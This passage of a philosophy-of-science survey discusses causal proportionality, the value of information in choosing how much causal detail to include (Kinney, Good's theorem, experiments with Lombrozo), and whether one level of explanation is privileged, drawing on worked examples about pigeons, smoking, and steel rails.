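This gerrymandered variable passes Woodward's test and covers more possibilities than "red or not". But "Sophie pecked because she saw something red, or got food, or was tickled, or had her brain stimulated" is a poor explanation, because we learn little from it about what happened. Similarly, ecologists who want to know why there are few rabbits would have to cite a single factor covering a rise in fox numbers, floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes. The rule picks out a level only if we require exhaustivity, and that level is far above any that scientists use.

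Franklin-Hall also considers adding a preference for stable causal relations, which hold under a wide range of background conditions. Red makes Sophie peck only if there is enough light, while food might do so only if the air carries its smell to her. The combined variable's relation to pecking depends on both conditions, so it is less stable than red's, which would favour "red". But one can build the conditions into the variable, so that its first value becomes "red in good light, or food in moving air", and so on. The resulting variable is completely stable but even more contrived.

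Franklin-Hall concludes that the rule needs a restricted set of variables, and that the restriction must come from outside the rule. One option is to allow only natural properties, those that reflect real divisions in the world. Another, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. This would favour psychological explanations, because we can change what people do much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that the best explanation would then depend on what technology is available.

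### Replies

Several philosophers have answered the first half of the objection by comparing how informative the two claims are. If being red or not determines whether Sophie pecks, then changing scarlet to cyan will stop her. The reverse does not follow, because Alice would also peck at scarlet and not at cyan, but she ignores crimson, which is also red. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* proves more generally that if a variable has a definite effect and makes a difference, so does every finer version of it, including one that covers only some of the possibilities. A claim about the proportional variable therefore implies the corresponding claims about all the finer ones.

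This is a good answer to the scarlet-or-cyan example, but it does not show that the coarse variable gives us more information than a complete fine-grained one. Someone with a chart of every shade and Sophie's response to it could work out that she pecks at all the reds and at nothing else. The coarse description is shorter, but the chart could also be used to predict how pigeons trained on other colours would respond to the same targets, if someone added their responses to it.

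Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulated proportionality in response to its critics. The new version drops the requirement that every change in the cause change the effect, so it no longer ranks "red or not" above the exact shade. It permits coarse variables without requiring them. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a fundamental physical description would satisfy the new version best, and Woodward responds that nobody has such a description. His response defends coarse explanations by appeal to what people can know, much as the examples in Danks's work do.

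*Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard 2020) answers the second half of the objection. On Woodward's account, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. We learn from "red or not" that changing only the colour of the target would have stopped Sophie from pecking. We can't learn this from the gerrymandered variable, because it leaves open whether somebody was also tickling her. It covers more possibilities but loses this information, so it isn't simply better than "red" in the way that "red" is better than scarlet or cyan.

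Blanchard traces the difference to the kind of possibility each variable adds. Crimson is an alternative to scarlet, since a target cannot be both all over, whereas tickling can accompany a red target. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* replies that one can redescribe the gerrymandered variable in terms such as "shown red, or tickled without being shown red", which makes its possibilities exclude one another. This weakens Blanchard's way of distinguishing the variables but leaves the main point intact, since we still cannot tell from the redescribed variable what would happen if only the colour changed.

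### Which possibilities count?

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, also requires a variable to be exhaustive, but only over the possibilities assumed in a given inquiry. If the target could have been any colour, "scarlet or cyan" leaves out most of the possibilities, so it is not a legitimate rival to "red or not". If the target is a paint chip from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, "scarlet or cyan" is exhaustive and proportional. McDonald says that the two variables never compete, but "red or not" is also exhaustive for the factory's chips. This is only a minor problem for the claim, since the two variables divide those chips in the same way.

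McDonald uses the same idea to defend ordinary causal claims. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, a poison, but he would also have died if he had eaten it. Critics infer that drinking hemlock is not proportional to his death, so requiring proportionality would rule out an obvious cause. McDonald considers three situations.

| Assumed possibilities | Proportional cause of death |
|---|---|
| Socrates drinks hemlock or takes none | Drinking hemlock |
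| The jailer can buy hemlock to drink or to eat, but not both, and Socrates must take what he gets | Consuming hemlock |
| Socrates could drink hemlock, eat it, or do both | Drinking hemlock, if we hold fixed that he eats none |

In the third situation, drinking and eating do not exclude each other, so McDonald represents them with separate variables. The same policy would separate Sophie's red target from the tickling. Woodward similarly advises using separate variables for factors that people can manipulate independently and that act through different pathways.

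These rules let proportionality give sensible answers, but the answers then depend on which possibilities we assume. McDonald treats this as part of a wider relativism about causes. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* accepts a similar dependence, on which the combined variable can be treated as the more proportional one if an inquiry includes tickling among the possibilities. In the usual story nobody is tickling Sophie, so the colours are the only relevant possibilities.

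A restriction to natural properties would not depend on anyone's inquiry, but it may give the wrong answers. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes a pigeon that learns to peck at red things and yellow things. "Red or yellow" seems an artificial way to explain why it pecked at a red target. Suppose physicists discovered that all and only red or yellow things reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye cannot distinguish from others. Being red or yellow would turn out to be a fairly natural property, but the explanation would be no better than before.

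Even "red" passes the test only if we ignore some possibilities. The survey points out that, on rare occasions, the particles in a red target could be arranged so that one flew out and killed the pigeon before it pecked. Strictly, then, only a "normal" presentation of a red target is enough to make the pigeon peck. Small differences in probability cause more trouble. If Sophie pecked at scarlet 98% of the time and at crimson 97% of the time, an exact test would distinguish them, even if nobody cared about the difference. David Kinney argues on such grounds that proportionality rarely favours coarse variables when causes are probabilistic, and proposes that a decision problem should determine the level of detail instead.

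### Which effect?

If we settle which possibilities count and ignore tiny differences, proportionality selects one cause variable for each effect variable. Eberhardt and colleagues prove no comparable result for effects. They argue that choosing an effect variable is a separate question, which often has no unique answer.

The numbers fit an invented gardening example. A seed always flowers in wet soil and never in dry soil, but the kind of flower depends on the soil.

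| | No flower | Red | Plain blue | Spotted blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wet, acidic soil | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Wet, alkaline soil | 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% |

A gardener could reasonably record the result in three ways. The first is to keep all four columns, which give the most detail. The second is to merge the two kinds of blue, because two thirds of the blue flowers are plain in either kind of wet soil and the gardener cannot influence the spots by choosing the soil. The third is to record only whether the plant flowers, which is the only useful distinction if the gardener wants an outcome that the soil makes certain. Eberhardt and colleagues present these as options and do not claim that one is correct.

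The choice of effect also changes which cause is proportional. If the effect is the flower's colour, the gardener must distinguish all three soils. If the effect is whether there is a flower, acidic and alkaline soil give the same result, so the right variable is "wet or dry".

Sometimes two effect variables are equally detailed, and the causal relations give no reason to prefer either. Suppose a treatment has four possible outcomes, and their probabilities depend on how someone carries it out.

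| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Second method | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The treatment has no definite effect on the four separate outcomes. If we merge outcome 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, each pair has a probability of 50% whichever method we use. The same is true if we merge 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both divisions give the treatment a definite effect, and neither is finer than the other.

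At most, then, proportionality gives a privileged level for each effect we choose. People who ask why Sophie pecked cannot make scarlet the proportional cause by wanting it to be, so the level is objective in that respect. But Danks could say that people's goals determine whether they ask about pecking, the number of pecks or the movement of each muscle in her neck.

Someone who believes in a finest level of description could answer that the only complete effect is the entire later state of the world. If the laws of nature never lead from two different states to the same later state, then every difference in the earlier state changes that effect, and the proportional cause is the entire earlier state. Proportionality can therefore support either "red" or the finest possible description, depending on whether the effect is Sophie's pecking or everything that happens next.

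## Can a decision problem fix the right amount of detail?

Sophie always pecks at red targets and never at others, so "red or not" captures everything that affects whether she pecks. Smoking only makes lung cancer more likely. When a cause works by changing probabilities, almost any further detail about it changes those probabilities slightly, so a rule that requires all the relevant detail will require nearly every detail.

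Kinney (2019), in *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations*, proposes that the right amount of detail depends on what the detail is worth to someone making a decision. Many philosophers have thought that a more proportional cause gives a more abstract, and therefore deeper, explanation, but Kinney argues that this is not generally true of probabilistic causes.

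### Why probabilistic causes favour detail

In The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo explain the problem with a measure that Arnaud Pocheville and colleagues proposed in 2017. It counts how much one learns about an effect E, on average, from finding out how someone has set its cause C:

Σ<sub>c,e</sub> q(c) · p(e|do(c)) · log<sub>2</sub> [p(e|do(c)) / p(e)]

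Here q(c) is the probability that someone sets C to the value c. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

Merging two values of C replaces their separate probabilities for E with an average. This loses information about E unless both values give E the same probabilities. Suppose 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, compared with 15% of people who smoke one brand and 16% of people who smoke another. If half of the interventions make people non-smokers and a quarter assign them to each brand, "smoker or not" carries about 0.06 bits of information about cancer. Distinguishing the brands adds only about 0.00007 bits, or roughly 0.1%, but a rule that ranks causes by information still puts the variable with the brands first.

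Kinney and Lombrozo point out that people constantly accept small losses of this kind. "Smoking causes lung cancer" omits the brand, the tar content and the number of years smoked, all of which make some difference. *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (2023) also applies information measures to the debate about levels. In it, Gebharter and Eronen found, to their surprise, that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous.

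Woodward replied in the comments on The Brains Blog that some coarse variables lose almost no relevant information. For example, the temperature and pressure of a thin gas preserve virtually all the information about its molecules that bears on its other thermodynamic properties. This is a fair reply for gases, where physics justifies the coarse description regardless of anyone's interests. For cigarettes, however, somebody has to decide how small a difference in risk can be ignored, and Woodward's rule does not include a threshold.

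### What a distinction is worth

Kinney (2018), in *Getting the Details Just Right*, describes a life-insurance agent, Smith, who is deciding whether to sell a policy to Jones. If Smith refuses all smokers, it is worth paying to find out whether Jones smokes, but not how many cigarettes he has smoked. If Smith would accept a light smoker, the number is worth paying for too. According to Kinney, an explanation of Jones's lung cancer has the right amount of detail for Smith if it contains all the information Smith would pay for and none that Smith considers worthless.

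Decision theory offers a way to calculate what information is worth. Suppose a variable divides a population into cells, and a person can find out which cell a case belongs to before choosing an act a. If u is the utility of the result, meaning how good it is for that person, the value of the division is

Σ<sub>cells</sub> p(cell) · max<sub>a</sub> E(u|a, cell) − max<sub>a</sub> E(u|a)

The first term is the expected utility of choosing the best act separately in each cell, and the second is the expected utility of choosing the best single act for everyone.

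In an invented example, a population is 70% non-smokers, 20% light smokers and 10% heavy smokers. A health programme prevents a case of disease with probability 0 for a non-smoker, 0.04 for a light smoker and 0.15 for a heavy smoker. Each case prevented is worth 100, so the expected benefit per person is 0, 4 or 15.

If the programme costs 3 per person, a planner who knows nothing about anyone's smoking should not offer it, because the average benefit is only 0.2 · 4 + 0.1 · 15 = 2.3. A planner who knows who smokes should offer it to all smokers, which yields

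0.2 · (4 − 3) + 0.1 · (15 − 3) = 1.4

per member of the population. Distinguishing light from heavy smokers adds nothing, since both groups should get the programme.

If the programme costs 6, it is no longer worth offering to light smokers. "Smoker or not" is worth 0.2 · (4 − 6) + 0.1 · (15 − 6) = 0.5, while the three-way split is worth 0.1 · (15 − 6) = 0.9. The three-way split is therefore worth obtaining only if its extra cost is less than 0.4 per person.

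| Cost of the programme | Value of "smoker or not" | Value of "heavy smoker or not" | Value of the three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows describe the same people and disease, and differ only in the programme's cost. That cost determines which two-valued variable is better and whether the three-way split improves on "smoker or not". In general, a variable keeps all the detail the decision needs if it groups together the cases for which the same act is best. At a cost of 3 that variable is "smoker or not", and at a cost of 6 it is "heavy smoker or not".

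The planner needed separate probabilities for light and heavy smokers to work this out. With the coarse variable, the planner doesn't have to classify each person in detail, but the reason for choosing it comes from a finer model, or at least from beliefs about what a finer model would contain.

### Free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker

In the table, the three-way split is never worth less than either of the coarser ones. This follows from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Getting free information before a choice never lowers expected utility, and raises it if the information might lead to a better act. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

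The proof is short. Let b be the best act for someone without the information. A person who learns the cell can still choose b, so the best act in each cell is at least as good there as b is:

max<sub>a</sub> E(u|a, cell) ≥ E(u|b, cell)

Averaging both sides over the cells turns the left side into the expected utility with the information and the right side into the expected utility without it. The same reasoning applies to dividing a cell further, so a finer split is never worth less than the coarser split it refines.

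The theorem is about expected results, so knowing more can still leave a planner worse off in a particular case. For example, a planner who learns that someone smokes heavily may pay for the programme and avert nothing. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker has precise probabilities, updates them in the standard way and always maximises expected utility. It also assumes that finding out does not change the relevant facts, as it would if a question about smoking led people to smoke less. A decision-maker might instead have an imprecise belief, such as that the programme helps somewhere between 2% and 10% of light smokers. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for imprecise beliefs under plausible decision theories.

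Good's theorem creates a difficulty for Kinney's rule that a good explanation leaves out worthless information. At a cost of 3, the two-way and three-way splits are worth the same, so the planner can't use expected utility to justify preferring the two-way split. The justification must come from something else, such as the effort of collecting, remembering or using the extra detail.

### When a coarser model wins

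In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. On this view, counting that cost turns the problem into an ordinary trade-off between the quality of a choice and the cost of making it.

Measurement is the simplest such cost. Suppose the programme costs 6 per person, and a questionnaire about the number of cigarettes costs 0.5 per person more than a question about whether people smoke. The finer split adds only 0.4 per person, so the planner should use the coarser one. But the planner could give the longer questionnaire only to people who say they smoke. They are 30% of the population, so it would be worth paying up to 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.33, for each smoker who answers it. The best level of detail therefore depends on both what the detail shows and how the planner collects it.

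Limited data can also favour the coarser model, as Liu and Meng's trade-off between bias and variance suggests. Suppose the programme costs 3, and the planner knows that it cannot help non-smokers but has to estimate its effect on smokers from a trial. The estimate for light smokers has a typical error of 2 percentage points. The error is about 2.8 points for heavy smokers, because there are half as many of them, and about 1.6 points for all smokers together.

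The true effect on light smokers is 4 points, and the programme is worth offering if the effect is above 3. A planner who decides separately for light smokers and trusts the estimate will wrongly exclude them about 31% of the time. The expected loss is 0.2 · 1 · 0.31, or about 0.06 per member of the population. A planner who pools all smokers estimates an average effect of 7.7 points and will wrongly exclude them only about 0.2% of the time. The coarser model yields about 1.40 on average and the finer one about 1.34, although they have the same value when the finer model's probabilities are known.

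An ideal decision-maker would avoid this loss. Someone with sensible prior beliefs would discount a surprisingly low estimate for light smokers given the result for heavy smokers, and would do at least as well with both numbers as with their average. A planner using the coarse model does better than one who has the detailed data but treats noisy estimates as exact.

Limits on memory and computation work similarly. A clinic that records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient has 1,024 kinds of patient to decide about. A nurse can remember a rule with two cases but not one with 1,024, and a computer that could apply the longer rule may not be available. In a reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward calls these limits resource constraints and distinguishes them from widely shared goals of causal reasoning, such as finding claims that apply in many situations. Resource constraints determine which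 of the correct models a particular person can use, but they don't affect which models are correct.

### Building variables from data and a utility function

One can construct variables from data instead of comparing variables that someone has already proposed. Chalupka and colleagues did this for the Pacific winds by merging states that have the same effects. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that this method sometimes keeps too much detail and sometimes too little. In an example they invented, smoking affects the age at which a person dies.

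| | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% |
| Smokes another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% |
| Does not smoke | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% |

Chalupka and colleagues' method keeps the brands separate because their probabilities differ slightly. It also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or older, because those two outcomes are equally likely in every row. Almost anyone would want to merge the brands and keep the two age ranges separate.

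Kinney and Watson replace both rules with rules based on a person's utilities. They merge two values of the cause if both are best for the person or if neither is. They merge two values of the effect if the person values them equally whatever the cause. Under their utilities, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, smoking Marlboro 1,772 and smoking other brands 1,729. Neither kind of smoking is best, so the two merge, while early and late deaths remain separate.

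Their algorithm takes a list of observed causes and effects, along with the utility of each pair, and proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a function that predicts utility from the cause.
2. Group together the values of the cause that have similar predicted utilities.
3. List, for each value of the effect, its utility in combination with each cause.
4. Group together the values of the effect whose lists are similar.

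Because the data are observational, a confounder could distort the groups of causes. But Kinney and Watson prove that only an exact numerical coincidence would make these groups combine two values that the true interventional probabilities would separate. An experimenter can therefore intervene once on each group, rather than on each original value, and then merge the groups that turn out not to be best.

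They tested the algorithm on 10,000 simulated cases with four causes and four effects, labelled −2, −1, 1 and 2. The earlier method merged causes −1 and 1, which give the effects the same probabilities. The new one kept these apart because their expected utilities were 4.5 and 7.5, and merged −2 and 2, which have different effects but the same expected utility of 2.25. This makes sense for someone who cares about the causes themselves, such as a smoker who enjoys one brand more than another. But separating −1 from 1 does not explain the effect any better than merging them.

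Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the Pacific data, 13,140 records of winds and sea temperatures on a 9-by-55 grid. The earlier method finds four wind patterns, including a westerly one that causes El Niño. Kinney and Watson assumed a person who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26°C. Their algorithm then distinguished only an extreme version of the westerly pattern from the rest. They interpret this as the classification of someone who very much wants to avoid El Niño and hardly cares about other weather.

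Kinney and Watson answer the objection that such an algorithm only returns the interests somebody fed into it by arguing that scientific discovery is itself directed at goals. They cite work by Wellen and Danks in support. A more direct answer is that the algorithm had to learn from the data which winds go with the temperatures the person dislikes, since the preference for 26°C is not about wind.

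A more serious weakness of the rule for merging causes is that it keeps only the distinction between the best option and all the others. In the smoking example, a person who cannot give up cigarettes would still want to know that, by their own values, Marlboro is better than other brands by about 43 units. The variable "smoker or not" omits this information. A variable built for one decision may therefore become useless when an option is removed, while the original three-valued variable would still work.

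### How people trade detail against brevity

Kinney and Lombrozo ran six online experiments with more than 2,300 adults in the United States to test whether people choose causal descriptions in this way.

In the first, 450 people read about an invented insect, the Bricofly, whose larvae may develop blue wings. In a cold tank 1% developed them, and in a warm, dry tank 70% did. The percentage for a warm, humid tank varied between participants. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various claims in a summary. The short claim was that a warm tank causes blue wings, and the detailed claim was that a warm, humid tank does.

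| Blue wings in a warm, humid tank | Information lost by ignoring humidity | People who rated the short claim above the detailed one |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 bits | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 bits | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 bits | 10% |

When humidity made no difference, the short claim received the higher average rating. At a loss of 0.01 bits the averages did not differ significantly, and at 0.06 bits the detailed claim was rated higher. The preference for brevity was modest even when the short claim lost no information, with only about a third of people rating it strictly higher. A second experiment, in which 483 people rated the short claim before seeing the others, gave similar results. In that experiment, 39%, 10% and 2% of people rated the short claim strictly higher at losses of 0, 0.04 and 0.11 bits.

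A rival explanation is that people favour whichever cause makes the largest difference to the probability of the effect. A third experiment, with 458 people, used temperature ranges for which the two theories made different predictions. Ratings changed with the amount of information lost and not with the size of the difference in probability.

The fourth experiment added a decision, in which people had to choose headache medicines for a pharmacy. Medicines with type 1 of an invented ingredient, Reptol, helped 85% or 98% of patients, and medicines with type 2 helped 70%. If the manager wanted every medicine that helped at least half of patients, the type did not affect the choice, and people rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the same claim about type 1 alone. If the manager required 80%, they preferred the claim about type 1, and more strongly when the loss of information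 was greater. Kinney's account predicts this pattern. But the results come from 372 people, after Kinney and Lombrozo excluded 408 others who failed comprehension checks. They report similar overall patterns when they include everyone.

People's ratings of a summary might reflect communication habits, such as sparing a colleague irrelevant detail, more than how they think about causes, so in a fifth experiment 400 people wrote down what they had learned. They more often wrote that either type of Reptol works when the type did not affect the decision, and more often distinguished the types when it did. The amount of information lost had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that people store a coarser model, because someone who writes "either type" still remembers that there are two.

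The sixth experiment tested whether people would pay extra for detail. In a role-playing game, 202 people saw the healing strengths of three mushrooms and two flowers, then bought a note card to consult later. A short card stated that mushrooms are stronger than flowers, and a longer one ranked all five remedies. When both cards cost 100 gold coins, a large majority chose the longer one, as they should according to Good's theorem. When the longer card cost 120 coins, many more people chose the short one, especially if the mushrooms were nearly equal in strength. In another version with 182 people, Kinney and Lombrozo replicated the effect of price but not the effect of how much information the short card left out.

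Together the experiments are good evidence that people dislike losing information and mind the loss more when it affects a decision. They are weaker evidence for the particular formula, because Kinney and Lombrozo tested only the direction of its predictions. The cases were simple enough to understand in a few minutes, and nobody has shown that scientists make the same trade-off.

The experiments also leave a gap in Kinney's account of explanation, because they concern general claims, such as that a warm tank causes blue wings, while the question about Jones is why one man developed cancer. Kinney and Lombrozo cite a 2017 study by Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people explaining particular events preferred concrete detail even when it did not help predict the outcome. They reply that explaining an event and describing a general pattern are different tasks that may have different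 standards. If so, the experiments do not show how much detail people want in an explanation of Jones's cancer.

### Is a useful explanation a deep one?

Suppose Smith used to insure some light smokers but now refuses all smokers. On Kinney's account, the best explanation of Jones's cancer for Smith used to include the number of cigarettes Jones smoked but no longer does, even though nothing about Jones has changed. A natural objection is that Kinney measures how useful an explanation is to someone, not how well it explains.

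The health programme example strengthens the objection. At a cost of 20 per person, nobody should get the programme, so every way of dividing the population is worth nothing. By Kinney's rule, the best explanation of the disease for this planner would not mention smoking, even though smoking may be the reason many people are ill. The distinction between light and heavy smokers would also be worthless to the planner if the programme averted as many cases among light smokers as among heavy ones, even if heavy smokers got the disease ten times as often.

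Kinney accepts that depth is relative to a person and a decision. Franklin-Hall had called a standard independent of anyone's interests a kind of holy grail for the philosophy of science, but Kinney does not think it is worth looking for. Kinney argues that nature determines which theories are true, but that there are many ways to state the truth, and what we care about will always guide the choice between them. A reader objected that seeking knowledge differs from deciding about a payout. Kinney replied that science sometimes pursues detail for its own sake, but the account is only meant to explain why people sometimes prefer less.

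A defender of Kinney could add that curiosity is also a goal, and that one can represent it as a decision problem. Imagine a person whose only task is to state a probability for each possible effect. If the effect e occurs, the person receives

log<sub>2</sub> [stated probability of e / prior probability of e]

Kinney and Lombrozo prove that, for this person, the value of the information lost by merging causes equals the amount of information lost. The measure can therefore apply even without a programme to run or a policy to sell, and smoking is again part of the explanation of the disease.

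But this answer no longer favours coarse explanations. A person who only wants accurate probabilities should distinguish two brands of cigarette whenever their risks differ at all, unless drawing the distinction takes time or other resources. Kinney's measure then selects the same variable as the information measure that Kinney and Lombrozo criticised as too demanding. Practical goals and limited resources can justify leaving out true causal detail, but curiosity alone can justify this only when the detail makes no difference to the effect.

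Standards that do not mention a decision also have problems. According to *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, philosophers widely agree that, other things being equal, an explanation is more powerful the better its facts would have let us predict the outcome. By that standard, naming a smoker's brand of cigarettes improves an explanation of their cancer if the brand is even slightly more dangerous than average. Kinney's doctoral thesis, *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation* (2019), argues that several recent measures of explanatory power do not reliably identify the deeper of two explanations at different levels of detail. Even if this is right, it does not follow that depth is usefulness, because depth might depend on something that nobody has yet measured well.

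Woodward's distinction between shared goals and personal constraints suggests that an explanation could be deep partly because it is general. "Smoking causes lung cancer" applies to far more situations than a precise claim about one brand over ten years, and this generality does not depend on Smith's sales policy. But Woodward doubts that there is a single correct way to trade generality against detail, and suspects that Kinney and Lombrozo doubt it too.

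Kinney's measure is therefore more convincing as an account of which details a person has reason to include than as an account of explanatory depth. Once someone specifies the options, utilities, probabilities and costs, the best division can be calculated. This makes Danks's goal-dependence precise for decisions of this kind. But someone who believes in a privileged finest level can accept every number in the planner's table, since they all come from the model with three kinds of people.

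## Is one level privileged after all?

When the health programme was cheap, the planner didn't need to distinguish light smokers from heavy smokers, but could learn this only from a model that included the distinction. A level of detail can therefore matter in one way and not in another, so it helps to separate three kinds of privilege.

- A level has metaphysical privilege if the facts at that level fix the facts at every other level.
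- It has explanatory privilege if it gives the best explanation of whatever happens.
- It has practical privilege if people should use it whatever they want to do.

A level can have one kind of privilege without the others. The motions of the molecules in a room determine its temperature, but someone choosing a heater should still think about temperature. Danks's thesis is about which theory is best for predicting, explaining or acting, so it conflicts with the idea that one level has explanatory or practical privilege. It leaves open whether some level determines all the others.

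The two strongest arguments for a privileged level support different levels. One is that the finest level is privileged because it determines all the others. The other comes from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who looked for the level with the strongest causal relations and argued that it is often a coarse one.

### The case for the finest level

Philosophers say that coarse facts supervene on fine ones, meaning that if two situations are alike in every fine detail, they are also alike in every coarser respect. The reverse is not true, since two patients can have the same total cholesterol but different amounts of LDL.

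The meaning of a coarse causal claim also seems to depend on finer facts. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (2023) shows that the same coarse relation can be confounded or unconfounded, depending on how someone sets the fine variables underlying the coarse cause. It concludes that coarse causal relations are typically defined only with reference to finer states.

However, fixing the coarse facts is not the same as explaining them. Some philosophers think that models combining several scales show that finer facts often fail to explain coarser ones. Alexander Franklin replies to them in a chapter of *Levels of Explanation* (2024), edited by Katie Robertson and Alastair Wilson.

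One of the main examples is a steel rail. If an engineer models the rail as a perfectly regular lattice of atoms and scales up the result, the model predicts that steel is far more brittle than it is. Real steel contains irregularities in the lattice, called dislocations. When something strikes the rail, the dislocations move and absorb energy that would otherwise strain the bonds between atoms. Where a hard structure called cementite blocks them, the steel may be brittle. To predict how a rail will behave, an engineer therefore needs models at scales from less than a nanometre to about a centimetre.

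The philosophers Robert Batterman and Julia Bursten conclude from such cases that reductionism fails, because averaging over atoms leaves out the structure at intermediate scales. In reply, Franklin agrees that the steel rail counts against methodological reductionism, the claim that scientists should always build their models from the bottom up, but defends worldly reductionism, the claim that more fundamental facts explain why the coarser models work.

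For steel, the explanation starts with the width of a dislocation, which depends on two energies. Atoms out of line with their neighbours across the dislocation add energy, which tends to narrow the dislocation. The distorted lattice on either side also adds energy, which tends to widen it. The dislocation settles at the width with the lowest total energy, and calculating this width requires only a few facts about the atoms.

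A standard model also gives the stress needed to move a dislocation:

σ = [2μ / (1 − ν)] · exp(−2πd / [(1 − ν)b])

Here μ and ν describe the material's elasticity, d is the distance between the planes of atoms that slide past each other, and b is the size of the lattice displacement. If ν is 0.3, raising d/b from 0.7 to 1 cuts the required stress to about a fifteenth. Metals bend because their high d/b lets dislocations move easily. Ceramics have a low d/b and break before their dislocations can move.

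An engineer can therefore ignore most of what the atoms do, and facts about the atoms explain why. This is a good answer to the claim that multiscale models are incompatible with reductionism. It also fits the examples of coarse variables with definite effects, where we could tell from the finer model which details were safe to leave out.

But the example supports privileging only a finer level over a coarser one, which doesn't establish that the finest level is privileged. The lattice model is itself coarse because it leaves out the behavior of the electrons in each atom. Franklin acknowledges that the elastic constants may come from measurement or from models at other scales, and that scientists usually define stress and brittleness at larger scales. Franklin also defends worldly reductionism case by case, and treats whether such explanations are available everywhere as an empirical question.

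Franklin also does not think that atoms are real and dislocations are not. The lattice explains why engineers can rely on models of dislocations, but dislocations are still essential to explaining why steel bends.

### Does fixing the facts explain them?

In another chapter of the collection, the philosopher Christian List gives a general theory of levels. A level of description is a way of dividing possibilities into groups, or a language for describing them. A level of reality is a set of facts of one kind, such as physical, biological or psychological. One level is higher than another if its facts supervene on the other's.

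On this definition, levels need not form a single sequence. Biology and geology may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other. There may also be no bottom level. Scientists have repeatedly thought they had found the smallest parts of nature, only to discover smaller ones. List claims only that an endless series of finer levels is coherent, not that these discoveries will continue forever.

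If levels became finer without end, each level would determine the coarser ones above it, but no level would determine all the others. Someone who thinks the finest level is privileged could still say that finer facts are always more basic than coarser ones. However, no level would be the most basic, so none would be metaphysically privileged.

List also argues that supervenience does not guarantee that one can translate coarse descriptions into fine ones. The argument is about numbers.

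1. A language has at most as many sentences as there are whole numbers, because each sentence is a finite string of symbols.
2. If there are infinitely many possible fine-grained worlds, there are more sets of such worlds than whole numbers.
3. So most sets of fine-grained worlds have no sentence in the fine-grained language that picks them out.
4. A coarse sentence, such as "prices are rising", is true in some set of fine-grained worlds, and nothing guarantees that this set is one of those that the fine-grained language can describe.

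Physics might therefore fix every fact about prices even if no sentence of physics meant "prices are rising". This is an important gap between metaphysical and explanatory privilege, but the argument does not show that any particular translation is impossible. Most sets have no description, but scientists do not choose the sets they talk about at random, so we can infer little about those sets from what is true of most. Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz have proved that supervenience guarantees a translation under two further conditions. List thinks one of these conditions is demanding enough to make such cases special.

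Franklin's explanation of steel shows why a few facts about the lattice are enough to predict how dislocations move, without needing to translate every sentence about rails into one about atoms. List's argument is more of a problem for someone who thinks physics could replace all the other sciences.

List thinks levels are probably features of reality and not just of our descriptions, because otherwise the success of sciences at different levels would be a kind of miracle. However, some levels of description are trivial. Robertson and Wilson point out that we can create a new level by dropping a decimal place from every measurement, and learn nothing from it. Higher levels could be real even if a lower level determined them all.

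### Are levels the wrong way to compare explanations?

The philosopher Angela Potochnik thinks opponents of reductionism should stop talking about levels. Many of them accept the reductionist's picture of explanations stacked in layers, in which the causes at each layer consist of the causes at the layer below. They disagree with reductionists only about which layer gives the best explanation. Potochnik argues that explanations in research rarely fit this picture.

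For example, scientists have several explanations of why some people are more aggressive than others. Neuroscientists study pathways in the brain, geneticists look for associated genes, and sociologists study people's social surroundings. Genes can influence the brain, but the brain is not made of genes, and surroundings also influence both the brain and behaviour. These explanations describe different causes, not the same cause in more or less detail.

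Philosophers who discuss levels usually compare two descriptions of one thing, such as a peg's shape and the arrangement of its atoms. In a causal model, moving from the atomic description to the shape means merging values of a variable. Potochnik doubts that scientists ever produce the atomic explanation of why a particular peg does not fit a hole. They more often have to decide which causes to include, and so which variables to add to the model. Simpson's paradox makes that decision difficult.

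Potochnik also denies that explanations can always be ranked by how general they are. Scarlet ibises are brightly coloured because they process pigments called carotenoids, and perhaps also because bright feathers attract mates. The pigment explanation also applies to dull birds that use carotenoids, while the mating explanation also applies to showy birds that use other pigments. Each is more general than the other in one respect. A biologist studying metabolism has reason to prefer the pigment explanation, and one studying sexual selection has reason to prefer the mating explanation.

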